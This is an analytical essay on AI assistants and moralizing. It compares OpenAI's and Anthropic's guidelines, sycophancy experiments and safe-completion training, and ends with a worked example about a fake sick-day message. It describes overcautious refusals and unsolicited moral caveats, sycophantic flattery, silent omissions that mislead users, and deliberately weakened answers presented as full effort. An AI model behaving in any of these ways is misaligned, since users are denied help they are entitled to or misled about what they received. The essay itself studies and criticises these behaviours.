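In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that a model fails people if it only follows literal instructions or seeks immediate approval. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse". As a compromise, OpenAI says the model may point out "overlooked consequences" and help the user reflect, for example when the user might later regret sending an angry email. The model must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide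 as a decision they have already made. Holding back a resignation letter would be hard to defend under this passage.

The passage also mentions choices that better serve a person's "deeper commitments". An assistant can therefore raise a moral concern by appealing to the user's own values. For example, if someone has said they want to be more truthful with their family, the assistant can remind them of that when they ask for help lying to their sister.

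These documents describe what OpenAI wants, and its models don't always comply. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of current behavior. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow it. OpenAI believes the results show broad improvement over time, though a small part of it comes from testing older models against newer rules. Even so, in the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.3 still condemned most of the harmful requests it refused, and much of that wording is hard to reconcile with a rule against judging users.

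### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that explains at length the character and judgment the company hopes Claude will have. The document lists lecturing or moralizing when nobody asked among the familiar failures of overcautious assistants, along with adding needless caveats and assuming bad intent on thin evidence.

Anthropic allows Claude to decline a request, help with only part of it, or suggest a safer way to reach the same goal. When Claude declines, it should say so, though it doesn't always have to give its reasons. It must not deliberately weaken an answer and present it as its best effort, which Anthropic considers dishonest.

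Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's text as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as an appeal to character and virtue. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model refused because a rule required it to. Anthropic lets Claude object on its own ethical grounds, as a conscientious objector might, so an honest explanation from Claude is more likely to be a moral one. Anthropic's permission to leave out the reason is therefore useful, because it lets Claude decline openly without voicing a moral judgment of the user.

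### Why speak up at all?

A moral concern often involves someone outside the conversation. Suppose a user wants a glowing reference for a babysitter who has left children alone. The parents who read the reference will bear the risk, and they can't object because they don't know that anyone is writing it. An assistant that keeps quiet out of respect for the user's choice ignores those parents' interests. The argument for speaking up is weaker when only the user stands to lose, as with the resignation letter.

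Honesty sometimes requires an assistant to speak up. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth is a lie of omission. If an assistant can see that a letter would expose the user to a lawsuit, it shouldn't keep quiet just to avoid seeming judgmental. But honesty requires it only to mention the legal risk, which it can do without calling the letter shameful.

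OpenAI's example of a forbidden white lie shows how an assistant can avoid both condemnation and false reassurance. A user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. In the forbidden reply, the assistant tells him that she surely will, which it has no grounds to promise. In the compliant reply, it says that it can't predict her response and offers to talk about rebuilding trust, without lecturing him on fidelity.

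The best experimental argument for speaking up comes from research on sycophantic assistants, which flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared how 11 models and human respondents reacted to people's accounts of what they had done. The models endorsed people's actions about 50 percent more often than the humans did, even when the accounts involved deception or other harm.

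The team then ran three experiments with about 2,400 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got a sycophantic response became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who got a non-sycophantic one. Yet they trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again. A developer that trained only on user satisfaction could easily make sycophancy worse.

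These results are a good reason for assistants not to endorse whatever users do, but they don't justify unsolicited caveats. The participants had brought a conflict to the chatbot, so its view of who was at fault was part of the answer. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet hasn't asked for such a view. The experiments measured people's intentions, so they don't show how many would have apologized.

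### Why hold back?

The simplest argument for restraint is that adults are entitled to make many decisions that others consider unwise or slightly wrong. An assistant usually knows very little about these decisions, because it hears one side of the story, in a few sentences, from someone who had no reason to explain everything. A friend who objects at least knows the person and will still be around afterwards.

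An assistant also reaches far more people than any friend. In 2025, OpenAI described its models as interacting with hundreds of millions of users. Friends can ignore one person's overly strict view of white lies, but if a popular model's answers express the same view, a huge number of people will get it in much the same words. They may also be influenced without noticing, as the participants in Hong Kong seem to have been when a chatbot argued with them about moral cases.

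For a related reason, OpenAI does not let its models choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. It says it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a fair worry, but restraint can only reduce a company's moral influence on its users, not remove it. Helping with a tobacco business plan is also a moral choice, and so was the 2025 rule that a model should stay neutral on euthanasia but state clearly that slavery is wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" involves value judgments.

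Philosophers have a name for overdoing morality. Driver (2005), in *Moralism*, defines moralism as the illicit use of moral considerations and distinguishes three varieties. An assistant could show any of them:

- Absolutism applies a moral rule without room for exceptions, as when an assistant won't help keep a surprise party secret because lying is wrong.
- Excessive demands turn an admirable act into a duty, as when it tells someone who gives a tenth of their income to charity that they ought to give more.
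- Some moralists present a consideration that isn't moral as though it were, as when an assistant treats a fondness for fast food as a failure of character.

Coady (2008), in *Messy Morality*, a book about ethics and politics, adds forms of moralizing that are also easy to recognize in chatbots. One is giving some moral concerns too much attention and others too little. An assistant might object to a rude word in a joke, then draft a grossly unfair contract without comment. Another is imposition, or pressing a moral judgment on people when it isn't one's place. This form comes closest to what users call preachy, because even a correct judgment can be out of place.

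Neither philosopher's account supports complete silence. If moralism is the misuse of moral considerations, those considerations must also have a proper use. Warning someone that a false reference could endanger children is surely an example. The accounts are more useful for distinguishing between complaints. A user who calls an assistant preachy may mean that it was wrong, that it asked too much, or that the matter was none of its business, and each complaint calls for a different correction.

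### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

Developers can avoid many of these disputes by giving models fewer occasions to refuse. In traditional refusal training, the model learns to judge the request, refusing if it seems harmful and complying otherwise. This works badly for questions whose answers have both innocent and harmful uses, because the same question could come from a locksmith or a burglar.

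*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes safe completion, an alternative that OpenAI used for GPT-5. It judges the reply instead of the person's intent. Training penalizes unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards helpfulness, whether direct (doing what the user asked) or indirect (for example, offering a safer alternative).

This changes what a model learns. Suppose, for example, that someone asks how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key. Graders score each reply from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward is one score multiplied by the other.

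| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for defeating the lock | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| How such locks work, and how to order a replacement key | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| "I can't help with that." | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The model scores highest here when it finds something useful that it can safely provide. A bare refusal scores lowest, though a system trained to refuse suspicious requests might have given it full marks.

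Adding "Breaking into other people's property is wrong" to any of these replies might or might not change its reward, depending on whether the graders considered the remark helpful, irrelevant or annoying. Safe completion should therefore reduce moralizing mainly by reducing refusals, and may do little about the tone of the refusals that remain. That would fit the study by Li and colleagues, in which GPT-5 still condemned more than half of the harmful requests it refused.

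Safe completion reportedly made replies to dual-use questions safer, made the remaining failures less severe, and substantially increased helpfulness, both in controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with o3, an older OpenAI model. Human and automated evaluators consistently preferred the new models' replies. The controlled experiments are better evidence for the method, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. These results don't show whether users felt less judged.

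### Does a partial answer hide something?

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* attributes part of the gain in helpfulness to partial answers that leave out actionable detail. Users rate such answers well above other kinds of refusal. But a user may not realize the assistant has left anything out.

A partial answer is deceptive if the user takes it to be complete. If someone asks for a chemical procedure with exact temperatures and gets a general description, they can see that the temperatures are missing. But suppose a tenant asks for every way to get out of a lease, and the assistant silently drops one because it seems unfair to the landlord. Even if every sentence in the answer is true, the tenant will wrongly think the list is complete and may make an expensive decision on that basis.

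In OpenAI's 2025 examples, the model was supposed to disclose some omissions but not others. When a user asked for an erotic story, the model was supposed to explain that it couldn't be explicit and then write a milder one. When a shop owner asked about common shoplifting methods, it was supposed to list them without detailed instructions, and the sample reply doesn't mention that anything is missing. Not mentioning it does little harm, since the owner only wants to recognize the methods. However, when local law required an omission beyond the company's own limits, the model had to tell the user what kind of information it had removed and why. Users might reasonably want the same explanation when the omission is due to the company's own caution.

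Sometimes an assistant would reveal dangerous information by admitting that it is withholding something. A person might describe mixing three chemicals and ask whether the model knows of any use for the result. If the model refuses only when the mixture is a weapon, its refusal confirms that the person has found one. For such cases, OpenAI told the model to answer as if it didn't know, and openly called this a lie of omission. Otherwise, OpenAI preferred refusing to answer over lying by omission. The exception makes sense for weapons, but it doesn't justify lying by omission when an assistant is merely uneasy about a lease.

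Outside those rare cases, a short notice such as "I've left out the quantities" would answer the objection. It needs no moral explanation and would meet Anthropic's standard of declining openly. The assistant may lose some goodwill if users like partial compliance partly because they aren't told "no". Zheng and colleagues found fairly good transparency ratings for partial compliance, but these don't answer the objection, because people can't mark an answer down for an omission they haven't noticed.

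*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but steers the model toward adding an explanation and constructive alternatives. The user then knows where the limit is and still gets some help. However, the explanation could itself become a lecture.

### One false excuse, four replies

Suppose a user isn't sick but wants a day off work. They explain this and ask the assistant to write a text message telling their manager, Dana, that they have food poisoning.

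Both companies' rules seem to leave room to help. OpenAI's 2025 rule against misleading third parties was a user-level rule, so an explicit request could override it, and a one-day excuse is probably too minor to count as illicit behavior. Anthropic holds Claude's own statements to a very high standard of honesty, but it treats helping a user to deceive someone mainly as a question of harm. The assistant might reply in any of these ways:

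| Type of reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Moralizing refusal | "I can't help you deceive your manager. Lying about being ill is dishonest and unfair to the colleagues who have to cover for you." |
| Help with a moral caveat | "Hi Dana, I've got food poisoning and can't come in today. Sorry for the short notice." Then: "Remember that honesty is the basis of any good working relationship." |
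| Help with a practical consequence | The same message to Dana. Then: "Check whether you'll need a doctor's note, because some employers ask for one." |

A bare refusal lets the assistant avoid helping with the lie without accusing the user. But the user gets no help and no reason, and may suspect disapproval anyway. There is good evidence that people dislike such replies, since unexplained refusals got the lowest ratings in the experiments on refusal styles. The refusal also does little for Dana. Anyone can write this message in half a minute, so refusing probably wouldn't prevent the lie, although no study has tested this.

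With the moralizing refusal, the user at least learns the reason, and the colleagues get some consideration. It might even dissuade someone who is wavering, because moral reminders change behavior on average, though they sometimes backfire. But the assistant condemns a person it knows almost nothing about. The user might be recovering from a miscarriage and prefer a simple lie to a painful explanation, or might have a manager who punishes people for asking for leave.

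The evidence doesn't clearly show that users dislike the moralizing refusal most. A refusal that mentioned harm got better ratings than a bare one, though it didn't accuse anyone of dishonesty. The prediction that such an accusation would cause resentment is based mostly on experiments about vegetarians and people who refuse on principle, and on the poor results of bossy feedback from a chatbot.

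When the assistant helps but adds a moral caveat, the user gets the message they asked for along with the assistant's objection. This reply is the hardest to defend on principle. If the lie is serious enough to deserve a reproach, the assistant shouldn't have written it, and if it isn't, the reproach is unnecessary. The remark about honesty changes nothing and requires no sacrifice from the assistant, so a user could easily take it for grandstanding. Users may not care about the inconsistency, though. In the Chatbot Arena votes, ethical caveats did replies little harm.

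The reply with a practical consequence gives the user useful information and leaves the decision to them. However, it doesn't address Dana or the colleagues, and it may even help the user lie more carefully. It can also become disguised moralizing if the assistant picks a frightening consequence to scare the user off. To check for this, the assistant can ask whether it would mention the same thing to someone who really had food poisoning. A doctor's note passes this test because a sick employee might need one too.

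There is little evidence for preferring this reply to the moral caveat. The petition experiment by Bolderdijk and colleagues suggests that people find practical reasons less hurtful than moral ones, but none of the chatbot experiments compared a practical caveat with a moral one.

For one day off from an ordinary office job, the practical reply still seems the best of the four. That is largely a value judgment, based on the view that the harm is small and the user bears most of the risk. Someone who thinks an assistant should never write a lie could choose another reply: "I'd rather not invent an illness, but you could send this: 'Hi Dana, I can't come in today and need to take the day off.'" This reply declines openly, doesn't scold, and may serve the user better, because they won't have to pretend they were ill when they return to work.

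The answer would be different if the user were the only nurse on a night ward. Other people could be badly hurt, so the assistant should ask who will look after the patients before it writes anything, and it can do so without commenting on the nurse's character. If the user wants a forged doctor's certificate instead of a text message, the assistant should decline and offer to help them ask for leave, much as OpenAI's model was supposed to do with the forged signature.
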